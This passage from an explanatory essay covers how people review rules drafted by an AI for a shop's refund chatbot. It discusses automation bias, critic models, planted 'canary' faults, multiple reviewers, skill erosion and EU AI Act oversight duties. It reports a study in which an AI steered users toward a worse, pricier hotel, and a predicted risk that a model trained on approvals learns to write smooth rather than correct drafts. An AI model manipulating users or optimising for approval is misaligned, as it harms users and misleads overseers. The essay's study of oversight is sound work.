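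The experiment closest to reviewing rules gave a less encouraging result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans that GPT-4o had drafted for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving their final opinion, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

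Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. People who answered them missed significantly fewer faults than those who did the what-if exercise, but not significantly fewer than those who did no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the odds of accurate feedback were about half as high with the questions as with no exercise. Because the two analyses conflict, there is little reason to add such questions to a review of rules.

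*AI Watchdog* (2026) also found no significant benefit from requiring extra effort. In the experiment, 150 people chatted with an AI that tried to steer their choices, for instance towards a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without protection, people followed 71.7% of the AI's recommendations. A well-timed warning that they could simply dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other figures.

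Tao's students had to give a reason for the decision they were making, whereas the written reply in the chat interrupted a conversation. That might explain the different results, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. For the shop, a one-line reason for each decision looks like the best of these options to try first.

### A critique from another model

A second model can list possible flaws in a draft. The reviewer then checks specific objections, which is often easier than coming up with them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues as the main evidence for this approach. People who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. If the manager's hit rate rose by half, from 30% to 45%, the number of faulty rules getting through would fall from 4.2 to 3.3.

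That may be too optimistic, because the summaries were fairly simple to check. Recchia and colleagues also point out that most research of this kind tests only whether people reach the right verdict, not whether they find the real flaw. A manager might reject the kettle rule because a critic objected to its tone, and then approve a politer version that still covers the dropped toaster.

Critics also raise false alarms. Suppose 6 of the shop's 40 rules are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty rules and 20% of the sound ones. On average, it flags 4.8 faulty rules and 6.8 sound ones, so most of its objections are wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid. In the worst condition in *Beyond Accuracy*, one AI overseer rejected nearly every correct answer.

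The other danger is that the critic may share the drafting model's mistakes. If both models misread "arrived damaged" in the same way, the critic won't object. Its silence may then reassure the manager, who makes an error of omission. Suppose the manager catches 70% of the faulty rules that the critic flags but, having relaxed, only 10% of the others. The number caught depends on how many of the 6 the critic finds:

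$$\text{critic finds 4:}\quad 4 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.1 = 3.0 \qquad\qquad \text{critic finds 1:}\quad 1 \times 0.7 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.2$$

The manager catches 1.8 faults alone. So if the manager trusts a critic too much, a critic that finds a few faults can leave the shop worse off than having no critic. These numbers are invented, but the students who inspected requirements did somewhat worse with ChatGPT than without it.

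One way to reduce this risk is to show the critique only after the manager has decided. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends this order for researchers who choose which studies to include in a literature review. The model's second opinion exposed human errors that could have left evidence out of the review. The paper doesn't measure how much this helps, and says this needs a separate study. A critic model from a different company might also share fewer mistakes with the drafting model, but the shop would have to test that on rules already known to be faulty.

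### Planted faults

Airport security software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The shop could likewise keep planting faulty rules instead of testing its manager only once. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training.

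Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that planted faults can measure how well reviewers catch faults. None of the experiments here tested whether planted faults also keep reviewers attentive. This is plausible because inspectors tend to miss rare faults, and planting makes faults less rare. If the drafting model improves until only 1 rule in 40 is faulty, adding 4 planted faulty rules to a batch of 40 raises the share of faulty rules from 2.5% to about 11%.

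A single batch with four planted faults is too small a test, though. The manager who catches 30% of faulty rules would miss all four 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). If missing all four always led to retraining, this manager would be retrained after about one in every four batches. The shop should add up the results over several months before drawing conclusions.

Planted faults can be subtle. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes how researchers altered scientific manuscripts to test AI reviewers. One kind of alteration reversed a statement but left the passages that contradict it unchanged, so a reviewer could find the error by comparing the two. The shop could similarly plant a rule that conflicts with one the manager has already approved, to test whether the manager looks at other rules at all.

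The method has drawbacks. Each planted rule takes time to write and review, and the software must block it from taking effect even if the manager approves it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted rules, or start rejecting sound ones out of caution, so the shop should track false alarms as well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may then concentrate on catching the planted rules.

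### Several reviewers

Adding reviewers helps only if the shop combines their decisions sensibly. Suppose three people review the 40 rules separately, and each rejects 30% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, as the first manager did.

| The shop drops a rule if | Faulty rules dropped (of 6) | Sound rules dropped (of 34) | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer rejects it | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
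| Any of the three rejects it | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| At least two of the three reject it | 1.3 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

A majority vote leaves more faults in the rules than a single reviewer does. Each person misses most of the faults, so two of them rarely object to the same one. If approving a faulty rule is worse than rechecking a sound one, a single objection should be enough to send a rule back for another look.

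The table assumes that reviewers miss faults independently, which is unlikely. Some faults are hard for everybody, because nobody thinks of the dropped toaster. Suppose half of the faults are like that, and each reviewer catches 60% of the rest, which still gives everyone a hit rate of 30%. The share that gets past all $k$ reviewers is then

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^k$$

With three reviewers, 53% of the faults would get through instead of 34%, or 3.2 faulty rules instead of 2.1. Ten reviewers would hardly do better, because half of the faults would always get through. At that point the shop would gain more from a list of unusual cases than from another reviewer.

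Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they all see the same suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), 410 people labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When a model suggested labels, people often took its suggestions, and the majority's labels moved significantly closer to the model's.

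The change means that agreement among five people partly reflected what the model had shown them. It doesn't mean that people made more errors, because many of these labels were a matter of interpretation. When the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the model, its scores improved. People felt more confident with suggestions but worked no faster. They took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions, though part of the extra time may have gone into answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

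The shop could keep its reviewers more independent by showing the draft to only one of them. Another could read the original complaint and a few related cases, and say what should happen in each. This would double the work, so it makes most sense for rules about money or customer data.

### The case that oversight wears people down

All these remedies assume that reviewers would spot more faults if they paid more attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents gradually erodes the skills needed to spot faults. Their argument starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens.

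To support this, they cite research that links long use of automation to weaker critical thinking and vigilance. They also cite studies of experienced developers who save effort by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Early evidence from brain recordings suggests weaker connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but those recordings don't measure how many faulty rules the same people would miss as reviewers.

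Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a model on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to write smoother drafts instead of better ones. This is a reasonable worry about a drafting model that learns from the manager's clicks, but they predicted it and did not observe it.

A manager is unlikely to lose much skill by reviewing 40 rules over a few months. The bigger risk is that, with the chatbot answering customers, a manager who no longer deals with complaints will know fewer cases like the dropped toaster and find it harder to think of one when reading a rule.

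To address this directly, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the shop, that might mean answering customers one morning a week. They also suggest enforced breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and making sure that the person who approves something doesn't benefit from its approval. They want companies to watch for warning signs too, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They draw these ideas from other research and don't test whether they improve oversight of AI agents.

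The opposing view is that companies should leave routine checks to machines. Software doesn't get tired, it can compare every pair of rules on a list, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. If people catch so little, companies lose little by taking them off routine checks, and those people can focus on harder questions.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement and regard expert attention as scarce. But they don't expect better tools or better-behaved models to make human overseers unnecessary. They also reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while it is still working.

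For drafted rules, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Software can check whether a refund rule has a time limit or contradicts another rule, but somebody has to tell it whether the owner would rather refund a few toasters that customers dropped than argue with them. The harder problem is that a manager who sees only the rules that software couldn't settle gets little practice with ordinary ones, which is another case of Bainbridge's irony.

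### Article 14 and the value of awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also relies on attentive people, because it requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard that output. They must also stay alert to automation bias. A shop's refund chatbot probably doesn't count as high-risk, but systems in areas such as health care can.

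These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Knowing about automation bias helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue samples in an invented medical task. A simulated AI was right about most samples but consistently wrong about one type. In the first experiment, with 175 people, those told nothing about the AI's reliability misclassified 29% of that type while it was advising them. People told that the AI was 80% correct misclassified 20%, and people told that it was 20% wrong misclassified 13%. The warning about errors didn't make people noticeably worse on the other samples.

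The wording may matter less than those figures suggest, because the two groups that received information didn't differ significantly. The only clear difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors.

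However, knowing that the AI makes mistakes isn't enough to prevent errors. In the first experiment, people who had received no information estimated the AI's error rate afterwards. Their average guess was 22%, very close to the true figure. They had evidently noticed its mistakes, but they had still followed its bad advice more often than the others. In a third experiment, people who had received the general warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who classified the samples without it.

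The hotel experiment suggests that timing may matter more than awareness. The warning shown during the chat changed what people chose, although they were no more likely to report noticing manipulation. For a drafted rule, the equivalent would be a note beside the approve button, such as "This rule has no time limit", rather than an annual training session.

Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate human supervision. A company could therefore warn its reviewers about automation bias, as Article 14 seems to encourage, and they could still make more mistakes than they would without the AI.
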